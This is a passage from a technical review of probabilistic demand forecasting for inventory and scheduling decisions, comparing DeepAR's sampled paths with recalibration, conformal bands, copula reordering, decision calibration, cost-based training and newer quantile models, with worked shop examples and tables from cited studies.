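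The rule uses only quantiles. Paths could have given the optimiser little more, because each step's cost depends only on that step's demand, and demand doesn't change how many servers the plan provides. Amazon used similar rules for more than 40,000 of its internal groups of servers at the time.

Arief (2026), in *deepbullwhip*, simulates a four-stage semiconductor supply chain in which each stage orders from the one above it. With DeepAR's forecasts the chain had the lowest total cost, 1,718, compared with 1,743 for a naive forecast and 1,908 and 1,960 for two other methods. But the saving over the naive forecast is only 1.4%, and the stage nearest the customer met a smaller share of its demand. The simulation also discards the paths. It takes a mean and a standard deviation from each forecast and sets the target stock for a delivery time of L weeks to

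(L + 1) × mean + z × standard deviation × √(L + 1)

where z depends on the costs of shortage and storage. The square root is correct only if forecast errors are independent from week to week, the assumption that could leave the shop short in its four-week order.

### Paths from other models

Two experiments with other models help show what paths add to a decision. In *Machine Learning for Master Production Scheduling*, Paull, Bubak and Stuckenschmidt (2025) planned 26 weeks of production for a maker of household appliances. The data covered 303 product-location combinations in 17 groups, and the products in a group shared a fixed capacity. The planner received either a point forecast or 270 scenarios.

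| Forecast from a neural network | Profit, as a share of the best |
|---|---|
| Scenarios from a negative binomial distribution | 100% |
| Point forecast plus whole paths of past errors | 99% |
| Point forecast alone | 91% |
| Scenarios from a Student's t distribution | 74% |
| Scenarios from a normal distribution | 8% |

The networks that produced distributions were feed-forward, so their samples for each week were independent. Whole paths of past errors keep the dependence between weeks, but decisions based on the two approaches earned almost the same. Either the dependence mattered little for this decision, or the networks' better distribution for each week made up for ignoring it.

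Scenarios built from past errors raised profit for the neural network but lowered it from 70% to 68% for exponential smoothing and from 78% to 71% for a model built from decision trees. The paper's breakdown by product group contradicts these totals. In the breakdown, scenarios built from past errors beat the point forecast in 50 of 51 comparisons, and the normal distribution earned between 66% and 100% of the best profit in every group. The 8% figure is therefore weak evidence against normal distributions.

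The value of scenarios also depended on the cost of storage. When storing a unit for a week cost as much as the profit on a sale, the plans based on point forecasts alone lost money. When storage was cheap, all methods earned similar profits because the best plan was to run the factory at full capacity whatever the forecast.

van der Heijden, Palensky and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop simulation testing of a probabilistic DR framework*, found no gain from paths for a battery that trades on the Dutch day-ahead electricity market. They forecast quantiles for each hour, joined them into paths with a model of the dependence between hours, and simulated trading in 2019 and 2020. The table shows profit as a share of what perfect forecasts would have earned. The ranges cover three ways of choosing the paths and three objectives, two of which put weight on avoiding bad outcomes.

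| Time to charge the battery | Point forecast | 2 paths | 10 paths | 100 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73% | 57–65% | 64–72% | 69–72% |
| 8 hours | 86% | 75–84% | 77–85% | 81–86% |

This agrees with Beykirch and colleagues' analysis that a fixed trading schedule needs only mean prices. A small set of paths gives a noisy estimate of those means, and a larger set brings profit back to that of the point forecast. Wang and colleagues used 9 and 15 paths, which is in the range where this noise still reduced the battery's profit. Their factory is a different problem, though, and paths could in principle help there.

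### Does a more accurate forecast lead to a cheaper decision?

In the factory study, more accurate forecasts mostly came with cheaper plans. DeepAR usually had the most accurate forecasts and the cheapest plans. When its two-week forecasts were worse, its plans were worse too.

Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026) found a similar pattern in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Forecasting Models by Multi-Echelon Inventory Cost*. They used seven models to forecast 28 days of food sales in Walmart's Californian stores. Each model gives a single number for each day, and they ordered exactly that number. One model is an LSTM network, but it doesn't produce a distribution or sampled paths as DeepAR does. In the table, a missing unit costs 5 and a leftover unit costs 1.

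| Model | Root mean squared error | Cost per day | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.207 | 3.704 | 62.0% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 2.260 | 3.674 | 63.2% |
| XGBoost | 2.294 | 3.839 | 60.6% |
| Gradient boosting | 2.296 | 3.854 | 60.5% |
| ARIMA | 2.636 | 4.258 | 57.2% |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.677 | 4.182 | 58.3% |
| Yesterday's sales | 2.909 | 4.521 | 53.4% |

In 19 of the 21 pairs of models, the more accurate one has the lower cost. The design makes this likely, because when the order equals the forecast, the cost is the forecast error with a heavier weight on shortages.

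Their results for different shortage costs show why the LSTM has the lowest error but not the lowest cost. Each day it leaves about 0.62 units of demand unmet and 0.63 units unsold, while the convolutional network leaves 0.60 unmet and 0.70 unsold. The convolutional network's total error is larger, but less of it is shortage, so it becomes the cheaper model once a missing unit costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a leftover one.

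Ordering the forecast amount is a poor rule at these costs. A newsvendor who loses 5 on each unit short and 1 on each unit left over should have enough stock on five days out of six, but orders based on even the best model's forecasts met only 63% of demand. A store could probably save more by ordering a higher quantile of forecast demand than by switching from one of the better models to another.

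The link between forecast accuracy and cost is weaker when the decision is more complicated than ordering the forecast amount. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) simulated the stock of parts at four dealers over three years. The average correlation between a model's error and its cost was −0.16 for absolute error and −0.06 for root mean squared error. If lower errors reliably cut costs, the correlations would be clearly positive. Croston's method, one of the older methods that DeepAR beat in the original paper's tests, had the lowest cost.

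In Paull and colleagues' comparison, the decision-tree model's point forecast had the best average rank on forecast error but came fourth in profit. Accuracy was a better guide to which products would do well under a given method. Across products, the rank correlation between profit relative to demand and a symmetric percentage error averaged −0.69, so products with smaller percentage errors tended to earn more relative to demand. The correlation was −0.02 for the root mean squared error, which grows with sales volume.

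Training can lower costs even when it makes forecasts less accurate. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) trained forecasters for a small power grid to minimize the cost of the resulting battery schedule, an approach the next section covers. In one of its two test cases, the absolute error was 8% higher for electricity demand and 57% higher for solar power than with ordinary training, but the grid's operating cost was €875 lower.

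Wojtasik and Bruzda's results contain the cleanest comparison, because their three smoothing methods share one point forecast, and therefore have identical absolute errors, but differ in the distribution around it. For Q = 25,000 and a 99% target, the cheapest of the three still cost 17% less than the most expensive with immediate delivery and 20% less with one-month delivery. DeepAR's point forecasts had a higher absolute error than this shared forecast in every configuration before the longer tuning. Yet with one-month delivery and a 97.5% target, DeepAR cost less than two of the three methods for Q = 25,000 and less than all three for Q = 50,000.

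The study also scored quantile forecasts, and on these DeepAR beat smoothing in all four configurations before the longer tuning. But it used the pinball loss at the 0.25 quantile, which is little help in judging a reorder level that depends on unusually high demand.

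## Can the paths or the training be corrected for the decision?

In Wojtasik and Bruzda's experiment, reorder levels based on DeepAR missed the target fill rate in all eight settings. A company that finds a similar pattern in its own records can correct the distributions before drawing paths, or correct the paths afterwards. It can also adjust the forecast for a particular decision, or train the network on costs.

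### Correcting one week's distribution

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match the frequencies seen in past data. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, give an algorithm that needs only forecasts and outcomes, so it works for DeepAR as well as for other models:

1. Collect past outcomes that the model did not train on. For each outcome y, compute F(y), the probability that the model gave to values of y or less.
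2. For each level p between 0 and 1, find the share of these probabilities that are p or less.
3. Fit an increasing curve R(p) to the shares. The recommended method is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls.
4. Replace each new forecast F(y) with R(F(y)).

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 0.95 quantile, then R(0.95) = 0.80, and the algorithm relabels that quantile as the 0.80 quantile.

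The shop's overconfident model has a 0.9 quantile of 126 units, which covers only 80% of weeks, so R(0.9) = 0.80. R(p) reaches 0.9 at p = 0.973, so the right order for covering 90% of weeks is the model's 0.973 quantile, 138 units.

DeepAR can apply the correction as it samples each path. At each step it draws a random number u, finds the level p at which R(p) = u, and takes the p-quantile of its predicted distribution as the sampled value. This corrected value then becomes the network's next input.

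A single recalibration curve for all forecasts corrects only their average error. A model that is overconfident in December and underconfident in June can remain so after recalibration. A separate curve for each season or product needs more data. With 52 weekly outcomes, the estimate of R(p) near 0.9 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Kuleshov and colleagues also note that recalibration can make a quantile worse if there is too little data or if the data change.

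They tested the method with a recurrent network that forecast daily sales of one grocery item in four stores. The network's 90% intervals contained fewer than half of the actual values before recalibration and about 90% after. In a simulation of ordering that item, using the recalibrated forecasts earned an average of $61,690 per store, while using forecasts from two other methods of estimating a network's uncertainty earned $60,894 and $60,082. The comparison doesn't include the uncorrected network's profit, so it doesn't measure how much recalibration added.

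### A test on perishable food

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment that does include the uncorrected model. It simulates orders for the 100 best-selling items in Favorita's data over three months. Items spoil after a few days, so ordering too much creates waste, while ordering too little leaves customers without goods.

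A neural network forecast sales for each of the next five days. Each day, the planner generated 5,000 random five-day order plans, estimated each plan's cost from 300 samples of demand, and placed the first order from the plan with the lowest estimated cost. The cost was the number of units wasted plus the number customers wanted but couldn't buy. A further comparison used a simple rule that always kept 1.5 times the expected demand in stock.

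| Planner | Wasted units | Missing units | Waste, share of units shipped | Stock-outs, share of units shipped | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated network | 7,466 | 9,327 | 2.2% | 2.8% | −16,793 |
| Uncorrected network | 3,148 | 17,358 | 1.0% | 5.4% | −20,506 |
| Simple rule | 13,699 | 11,817 | 4.1% | 3.5% | −25,516 |

Malik and colleagues put the improvement from recalibration at 14%, but the rewards in their table imply 18%.

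The recalibrated planner wasted 4,318 more units than the uncorrected planner and left 8,031 fewer units of demand unmet. It was therefore cheaper only if a wasted unit cost less than 8,031 / 4,318 = 1.86 times as much as a unit of unmet demand. In Kuleshov and colleagues' simulation, the store bought an item for $1.29 and sold it for $1.99, so a wasted unit lost $1.29 and a missed sale lost $0.70, a ratio of 1.84. At those prices, the two planners in the table would have cost almost the same.

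This calculation applies only to plans made for equal costs. If the planners had known that waste was more expensive, both would have ordered less, and recalibration might still have helped. The simulation also treats recorded sales as demand, so it misses customers who found the shelf empty.

### What weekly corrections leave out

The network in this experiment forecast each day separately, and Malik and colleagues corrected each forecast on its own. They note that directly recalibrating a joint distribution is computationally intractable without approximations.

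Correcting each week separately with an increasing curve changes the values on the paths but not their order within that week. If path 17 has the highest demand in week 2 before the correction, it still has the highest afterward. The copula, which describes the dependence between weeks, therefore stays the same.

In the earlier example of the shop's four-week order, demand has a correlation of 0.5 between weeks and the target is a 95% chance of having enough. The model treats the weeks as independent and gives each a standard deviation of 20 instead of 30.

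| Forecast | Order for four weeks | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 466 | 76% |
| Each week recalibrated | 499 | 85% |
| Each week and the dependence correct | 556 | 95% |

Recalibrating the weekly forecasts can even make the forecast of the total worse. The model in the section on calibration wrongly treated the weeks as independent and gave each a standard deviation of 47 instead of 30, but these errors cancelled in the four-week total. Correcting only the standard deviation would reduce the shop's order from 556 to 499 units.

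Correcting DeepAR's one-step distribution before sampling can also leave multi-step intervals too narrow. In the earlier example of a network that underestimated persistence, the one-step intervals already had the right coverage, so R(p) = p and recalibration would change nothing. The 90% interval ten steps ahead would still cover only 81% of outcomes.

A planner who needs only the total can apply the same algorithm to past totals. For the recalibrated forecast in the table, the correct order is the model's 0.995 quantile. Only about one in 200 paths lies above that level, so the shop would need thousands of paths. It would also need a separate curve for each span of weeks.

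### Bands around whole paths

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from past errors, without assuming a shape for their distribution. It can also produce a band that contains a whole path with a chosen probability. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe a version that scores each path by its largest error:

1. Forecast n past series that the model did not train on.
2. Divide each week's absolute error by the typical error for that week of the horizon, and keep the largest result as the score of the series.
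3. Sort the scores. For a 95% band, take the score at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it c.
4. Draw a band around the new forecast that extends c typical errors to each side in every week.

With 99 past series, c is the 95th smallest score. If the new series behaves like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it is no larger than c with 95% probability. This coverage holds even if the forecast is poor, but the band then becomes wide.

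*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tests a different method, adapted from 2021 work on recurrent networks. It builds an interval for each week and divides the permitted error equally among the weeks. For a 95% band over 52 weeks, each interval may miss only about once in 1,000 cases, so the method needs at least 1,039 past series, compared with 19 for the largest-error method.

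Both guarantees require past and future series to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *JANET* (2024), a method for building such bands, has an exact guarantee across independent series but only an approximate one within a single series. A retailer's products aren't independent, because Christmas and the economy affect all of them. The held-out errors also come from earlier weeks than the forecasts.

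Coverage can be good on average but poor in some conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) simulated series with different regions of behaviour and aimed for 90% joint coverage. In one setting, the method that divides the error among periods covered about 92% of paths overall but only 68% in one region. A method that relies more on nearby past cases kept regional coverage closer to the target and usually gave smaller prediction sets. But when there are few similar cases, a single extreme error can make its prediction set very large.

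Perez-Diaz and colleagues stress that a band gives no probabilities for events inside or outside it, so an optimiser can't use it to calculate an average cost. The optimiser can use a band for robust planning, where the plan must work for every path inside the band, but this can be very cautious. For independent weeks, the shop's 95% band from the earlier section was 100 ± 75 units in each of the four weeks. A plan that covers every path in the band needs 4 × 175 = 700 units, although 499 are enough in 95% of cases.

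The shop could instead shrink the band until the resulting order ran out in 5% of past cases. A band of 100 ± 25 would achieve this, even though it contains the whole path only about 12% of the time. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (2026) applies this approach to scheduling power plants and reserves, sizing the prediction set by how often the resulting schedule violates its operating limits. In tests on two model power systems, this generally brought reliability closer to the target and lowered average operating cost, compared with sizing the set by coverage.

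### Putting the samples back in order

An optimiser that averages over paths needs the dependence between weeks, so the planner has to restore it. Weather forecasters have the same problem. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) notes that most methods for correcting weather forecasts treat lead times as independent and so don't produce realistic scenarios.

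One remedy is the Schaake shuffle, which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2004. It rearranges the corrected samples for each period to match the order of values in past records. Suppose the shop has four corrected samples for each of the next three weeks: 70, 90, 110 and 130 for week 1, 65, 95, 105 and 135 for week 2, and 75, 85, 115 and 125 for week 3. The shop then picks four past three-week stretches and ranks their four values for each week.

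| Path | Past stretch | Rank in each week | Reordered samples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 75, 90 | 1, 1, 2 | 70, 65, 85 | 220 |
| 2 | 120, 130, 110 | 3, 4, 3 | 110, 135, 115 | 360 |
| 3 | 95, 100, 85 | 2, 2, 1 | 90, 95, 75 | 260 |
| 4 | 140, 115, 125 | 4, 3, 4 | 130, 105, 125 | 360 |

The samples for each week are unchanged, so the weekly calibration stays the same. In the past stretches, slow weeks tended to occur together, and the new paths have the same pattern.

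If the shop mixed past stretches from December and June, the December ones would rank high in all three weeks, and the shuffle would overstate the dependence between weeks. Ranking past forecast errors instead of past demand avoids this, because the forecast already accounts for Christmas. *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) criticises the standard method for ignoring current conditions, and uses past dates when the forecast was similar to the current one.

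Ensemble copula coupling takes the ranks from the uncorrected forecast. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) proposed it because a weather simulation contains information about how today's conditions will develop. Applied to DeepAR, it would correct each week's samples and keep the ranks of the original paths. That helps if DeepAR has learned the dependence well and the weekly distributions badly, but it can't repair weak dependence in the paths. According to *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022), studies of weather forecasts have often found that the two methods perform about equally.

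### Correct for the action taken

A planner may not need every probability to be right. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define a forecast as decision calibrated if, on average over all cases,

expected cost of the chosen action under the forecast = actual cost of the chosen action

The equation must hold for every cost function and every rule for choosing actions in a stated set.

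Suppose next week's demand will be either 100 or 200 units, and the shop can order either amount. At the shop's usual costs, ordering 100 units costs 900 if demand is high, and ordering 200 units costs 100 if demand is low, so the shop should order 200 whenever the probability of high demand is above 10%. The table shows four forecasts that the model makes equally often.

| Forecast probability of high demand | Actual frequency | Order |
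|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 100 |
| 8% | 4% | 100 |
| 20% | 30% | 200 |
| 60% | 50% | 200 |

All four probabilities are wrong, but on average the forecasts match the actual frequencies, at 5% when the shop orders 100 and 40% when it orders 200. The predicted and actual costs are both 52.5, and every order is the right one.

Full calibration would require each of the four rows to match. A real network gives almost every product a different forecast, so hardly any forecast occurs often enough to check. Decision calibration groups forecasts by the action they lead to, so there are only as many groups as actions. Zhao and colleagues prove that the data needed for this grow only polynomially with the number of actions and possible outcomes. For full calibration, the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

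Their algorithm searches for the way of grouping forecasts that gives the largest average gap between forecast and outcome. It shifts the forecasts in each group by that group's gap, and repeats until no large gap remains. Apart from sampling error, the correction does not increase the squared error.

In a test on images of skin lesions, a hospital had to decide whether to treat each patient. Before the correction, its actual losses were usually much larger than the model predicted, and afterwards the two almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated cost functions, however, the decisions improved only slightly. The correction would therefore help a hospital or shop more with budgeting than with making better choices.

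The check applies to chosen actions, so it can detect the optimizer's curse. In the earlier promotion example, the retailer chose the product with the highest forecast. That forecast averaged 123, but the retailer earned 100. Each product's forecasts were unbiased overall but too high in the weeks when the retailer chose that product. Grouping past cases by the chosen product would show the gap between forecasts and earnings.

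*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers a planner who knows only that a forecast is decision calibrated and wants the best worst-case result. The best policy based on the forecast is to act as if it were correct, so extra caution does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

### Decision calibration over several periods

*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) extends the idea to a controller that chooses a plan for several periods. Forecast errors must average zero after each is weighted by its effect on the value of the chosen plan.

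For a battery that buys one unit at 4 a.m. and sells it at 8 p.m., the weights are −1 and +1. If both price forecasts are 5 too high, the errors cancel and the predicted profit is right. Errors at other hours don't affect that day's predicted profit. But an operator who picks the hours with the best forecast prices will tend to buy when the forecast is too low and sell when it is too high. The weighted errors can then be positive on average, making the predicted profit too high, even if the forecast for each hour is unbiased.

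Preciado tested two corrections on synthetic data: a decision-specific one that used the weights from the chosen plans, and a general correction of the forecast with the same number of adjustable terms. The decision-specific correction cut expected cost by 2.6%, while the general one cut it by 3.2% and did better in all 200 repetitions. Both kept the gap between predicted and actual value within a preset tolerance, even when the mix of starting situations changed. Preciado could not show that the uncorrected forecaster met that tolerance for any mix in the range.

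These results support checking forecasts against the decision, but not tailoring a correction to it. The controller also committed to each plan in advance, so the experiment doesn't cover a shop that replans every week.

### Training on the cost

All these methods leave the trained network as it is. Decision-focused learning changes the training objective. In the form that *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) credits to Elmachtoub and Grigas, the loss for each training case is

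cost of the plan chosen from the forecast − cost of the best plan for the actual outcome

For the shop's weekly order, the lowest cost in hindsight is zero, so the loss equals the newsvendor cost. Training on this loss is the same as training a model to forecast the 0.9 quantile.

Log-likelihood rewards a better fit anywhere in the distribution, even in regions that never affect an order, whereas the decision loss rewards only changes that lead to a cheaper plan. Training on the decision loss can help when a network can't fit everything well, but not when the forecast already contains all that the decision needs. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) notes this limit in the classical setting, where the cost is proportional to the uncertain quantities and a correct forecast of their means is enough. The scheduled battery was an example of this setting.

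Training on decisions is also technically harder. A small change in the forecast often leaves the chosen plan unchanged, and a slightly larger one makes it jump to a different plan. Gradient descent then has no slope to follow. Zhou, Arık and Wang (2023), in *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management*, avoid this by fixing a simple ordering rule. In each period, the company orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to the forecast demand over the delivery time of L periods. The stock in any period is then

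stock = forecast of L periods' demand − actual demand over those periods

A positive inventory level means leftover goods and a negative one means a shortage. The total cost includes charges for leftovers, shortages and fluctuating orders. Training can backpropagate this cost to the forecast.

The experiments used 334 monthly series from the M3 competition and daily grocery sales from Favorita. One model multiplies demand from a season earlier by a single learned number, and the other is an LSTM encoder-decoder. The table shows how much each model's cost fell when it was trained on total cost instead of squared error, at the lower of two charges for fluctuating orders.

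| Data and model | Equal costs | Missing unit costs 10 times as much | Leftover unit costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3, scaling model | 9% | 20% | 22% |
| M3, LSTM | −10% | 8% | 49% |
| Favorita, scaling model | 13% | 45.7% | 8% |
| Favorita, LSTM | 9% | 23% | 54.0% |

The savings are largest when the two costs are very different, and on M3 the LSTM did worse with equal costs.

The largest gains are weak evidence on whether training on cost beats a good probabilistic forecast. The models trained on squared error forecast the mean, and Zhou and colleagues set the safety stock to zero, so these models ordered up to the mean whatever the costs were. The shop in the first section could cut its expected cost from about 120 to 53, or 56%, by ordering the 0.9 quantile of the same forecast instead of its mean. A fairer test would compare training on cost with ordering the quantile of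 DeepAR's paths that fits the costs.

### One model for one set of costs

A network trained on one cost function may work badly for another. Suppose a network trained on the shop's usual costs learns to output 138. Then the supplier stops taking back unsold goods, and a leftover unit costs 9, as much as a missing one. The best order is now 100 units, with an expected cost of 215 a week, but the network still outputs 138, which has an expected cost of 372. With sampled paths, the shop would use the median instead of the 0.9 quantile.

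Zhao and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where one company may sell a diagnostic model to many hospitals that offer different treatments. Even a single hospital's costs change when a new treatment becomes available. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of costs.

For one-period orders, a network trained on the pinball loss at many quantile levels can be used for any ratio of shortage cost to leftover cost. Costs that depend on several periods don't reduce to one such ratio.

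Decision calibration is a broader answer, because one forecaster can satisfy it for a collection of decisions. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm covers every cost function with up to a chosen number of actions. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* describes this as a practical advantage. But a shop that can order any quantity in any of eight weeks has a vast number of possible plans, so it would have to restrict the collection to a few kinds of decision.

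Zhou and colleagues also tried an objective that needs no unit costs. It measures leftover stock, shortages and order fluctuations relative to a naive forecast. This worked tolerably for the scaling model but failed for the LSTM. On M3 with equal costs, the LSTM's total cost was 17,188 when trained on this objective and 5,826 when trained on squared error.

One suggestion for future work is to train a network on squared error first and then fine-tune it on cost. A company could adapt this to DeepAR by training it on log-likelihood and then fine-tuning a copy on the cost of each important decision. When costs change, the company could still use sampled paths from the original network to make a new plan.

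## Do newer forecasting models give better paths than DeepAR?

Most of the models that now lead forecasting benchmarks output quantiles for every future period at once, instead of sampling paths as DeepAR does. A planner who needs paths has to build them from the quantiles. A few recent models generate a whole path at once, and one proposal replaces sampled paths with a fixed set of scenarios, each with its own probability.

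### Quantiles in a single pass

A direct quantile forecaster reads the history once and outputs several quantiles for each future period. For the shop's three weeks and the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, it outputs 27 numbers. Training minimises the sum of the 27 pinball losses, so each output moves towards its own quantile.

The network never feeds a forecast back into itself, so an error in week 7 can't spread to week 9. The modeler doesn't have to choose a family of distributions, and the quantiles contain no Monte Carlo error. Nine quantiles can also roughly describe a week in which a product will sell either very little or a lot, which DeepAR's negative binomial can't do.

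But the 27 quantiles don't describe how the weeks depend on each other, so they don't determine the distribution of a total or a peak. They also cover only the levels used in training, and Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that extrapolating beyond those levels is unreliable. If a missing unit costs the shop 19 times as much as a spare one, the shop needs the 0.95 quantile, which a network trained on levels from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't provide. DeepAR can produce a quantile at any level, although its high quantiles depend heavily on the chosen distribution family.

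### Where DeepAR stands now

Most benchmarks score each period separately, which favors direct quantile forecasters because they predict each period's quantiles but not the dependence between periods. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models on 100 forecasting tasks from fields such as energy, retail and cloud computing. Their main probabilistic score is the pinball loss at the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. A model's skill is the percentage by which its average loss is lower than that of a naive forecast, which repeats the values from one season earlier.

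Chronos-2, an Amazon foundation model that outputs quantiles directly, had a skill of 47.3%. The researchers trained five models, including DeepAR, separately on each task. The best of the five, the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), had a skill of 32.2%, and DeepAR's was lower.

Sampling noise explains very little of this gap, since using 100 paths raises a calibrated model's expected loss by only about 1%. TFT also outputs quantiles directly, but its loss was about 29% higher than that of Chronos-2, so the result doesn't prove that quantile output is better than sampling. Much of Chronos-2's lead probably comes from its pretraining on a large collection of other series.

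The benchmark also gives every task equal weight, and some of its datasets have fewer than ten series, whereas AWS recommends hundreds for DeepAR. Data from a retailer with thousands of related products would suit DeepAR better than the average task does. Shchur, Ansari and several of their co-authors also helped build Chronos-2. That model is pretrained and ran much faster, taking a median of 0.8 seconds per 100 series, compared with 829 seconds for TFT, which probably spent most of that time on training.

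Covariates can matter as much as the choice of model. On 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, Chronos-2's skill was 47.0% with them and 40.9% without. Most of the pretrained models in the benchmark don't use covariates, so a shop that switched from DeepAR to one of them could no longer include its planned promotions in the forecast.

In a smaller comparison, *From Samples to Scenarios* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepAR on five public datasets. DeepAR's CRPS was worse than exponential smoothing's on three of them, including hourly electricity use, where it scored 0.997 against 0.376. The original DeepAR paper reported a total error of only 7% on electricity data. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but losing to exponential smoothing by so much suggests that the settings didn't suit DeepAR.

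Besher and colleagues ran DeepAR and other models once each on three datasets and found no overall winner. Quantile-based foundation models ranked first by CRPS on two of them, monthly airline passengers and Belgian COVID-19 cases. The airline dataset is a single series of 144 months, so DeepAR had no related series to learn from.

### Amazon's attempt to repair inconsistent quantiles

Amazon's forecasters encountered the problem of missing dependence between weeks years before these benchmarks. In 2018 their quantile network, MQRNN, forecast total demand over many spans of weeks as well as for single weeks. A 52-week year contains 1,378 such spans, counting single weeks. *Sample Path Generation for Probabilistic Demand Forecasting* (Madeka, Swiniarski and colleagues) showed that these forecasts could be so inconsistent that no joint distribution fitted them.

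Suppose the network's quantiles for the shop imply a standard deviation of 30 for week 1, 30 for week 2 and 65 for the two-week total. By the earlier formula for the variance of a total,

covariance = (65² − 30² − 30²) / 2 = 1,212.5

Dividing the covariance by 30 × 30 gives a correlation of 1.35, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The standard deviation of the forecast for the total is only 8% above the largest possible value, 60, but an optimiser that needs to sample both weeks together has no valid joint distribution to sample from.

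Madeka and colleagues repaired such forecasts in four steps:

1. Fit a distribution to the quantiles of each span and read off its variance.
2. Solve for the covariance between every pair of weeks, as above.
3. Blend the resulting matrix with one that is certain to be valid. Their preferred choice gives every pair of weeks the same correlation, the average of the correlations in the first matrix.
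4. Draw paths from a lognormal distribution with the blended covariances.

If the shop blended its matrix with one for independent weeks, the second matrix would need a weight of at least 26% to bring the correlation down to 1.

They tested the repair on 13,000 Amazon products. The table shows each method's pinball loss relative to that of MQRNN's own quantiles, which is set to 100.

| Method | 0.9 quantile | Median | 0.1 quantile |
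|---|---|---|---|
| Independent weeks | 122 | 101 | 177 |
| Same correlation between all weeks | 104 | 100 | 120 |
| Variances fitted to the longest span | 108 | 103 | 112 |

Assuming that weeks are independent hardly affects the median but makes the outer quantiles much less accurate. For products with steady sales, the network's safety stock, which is the gap between its 0.9 and 0.5 quantiles, grew slightly faster than the number of weeks. The safety stock for nine weeks was more than nine times that for one week, whereas independence would make it only three times as large. Forecast errors at Amazon evidently persist from week to week.

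The repair still lost accuracy, and the dependence between weeks was not the only reason. In the first week, where that dependence can't matter, the 0.9 quantile loss was 114 whether the weeks were independent or equally correlated. The likely cause is the lognormal distribution, which also suits slow-selling products badly because it produces neither zeros nor whole units.

Madeka and colleagues also tried models that generate paths directly, including a version of WaveNet, a network first built for audio. Like DeepAR, it draws one week at a time and uses each draw as input for the next. Its loss at the 0.9 quantile was 103 for the first week and 154 three weeks later. They attribute the increase to errors that compound along the path.

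Compounding can't be the whole explanation, because the loss of WaveNet's median was already 205 in the first week, before it had fed anything back. Its output format may be partly responsible. The network chose among 256 equal ranges between zero and twice the product's highest demand of the past year. If a product sold 1,280 units in its best week, each range would be 10 units wide, and a typical week with 5 sales would fall in the lowest one. The study didn't test DeepAR, which outputs a distribution over counts and scales each product by its average, so WaveNet's result is weak evidence about DeepAR.

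### Building paths from quantiles

Today's quantile models forecast each period separately, so their users have to supply the dependence between periods. This step, called completion, amounts to choosing a copula. Independent completion draws a separate random quantile level for each week, and perfectly dependent completion uses one random level for all weeks.

A method from Baron and colleagues lies between these extremes. It estimates the correlation between neighbouring periods from the history of the series, and then builds each path as follows:

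1. Draw a normal random number g(1) for the first week.
2. For each later week, set g(t) = ρ × g(t − 1) + √(1 − ρ²) × ε(t), where ρ is the estimated correlation and ε(t) is a new normal random number.
3. Convert each g(t) into a level between 0 and 1 with the normal distribution function.
4. Read off the demand at that level from the week's forecast quantiles.

Suppose ρ is 0.5, the shop's weekly forecasts are normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, and the random numbers are 1.2, −0.3 and 0.5. The values of g are then 1.20, 0.34 and 0.60, the levels are 0.88, 0.63 and 0.73, and the path is 136, 110 and 118 units. Because the first week is busy, the next two are busier than they would be if ρ were 0.

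Yao and colleagues compared eight completions in October 2026 for two leading quantile models, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-3. They used fps-bench, a benchmark that they built from 94 of the fev-bench tasks to score whole paths. It combines six scores:

- the energy score of the path,
- the energy score of its starting level and its changes from one period to the next,
- the variogram score,
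- the CRPS of the total over the horizon,
- the CRPS of the highest value,
- the CRPS of the time at which the series first exceeds its recent maximum.

As in fev-bench, the score is the percentage by which a model's average loss is lower than the naive forecast's. The table gives the scores of five completions, each with the better of two rules for filling in the tails.

| Completion | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
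|---|---|---|
| Same level in every period | 46.0% | 47.4% |
| Independent levels | 47.5% | 49.2% |
| Patterns from blocks of past data | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| Vine copula, built from pairs of periods | 52.1% | 53.6% |
| Correlation with the previous period | 52.7% | 54.5% |

The other three completions scored between the independent one and the best one, which uses only one number estimated from the history but did better than much more elaborate models of dependence. For TimesFM-3, using the best completion instead of independent levels cut the average loss by about 10%.

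Holding demand constant beyond the outermost quantile keeps every path at or below that quantile. Extending the tails instead raised TimesFM-3's score from 53.4% to 54.5% with correlated levels, but lowered it from 49.2% to 47.5% with independent levels, perhaps because independent draws from longer tails produce isolated spikes.

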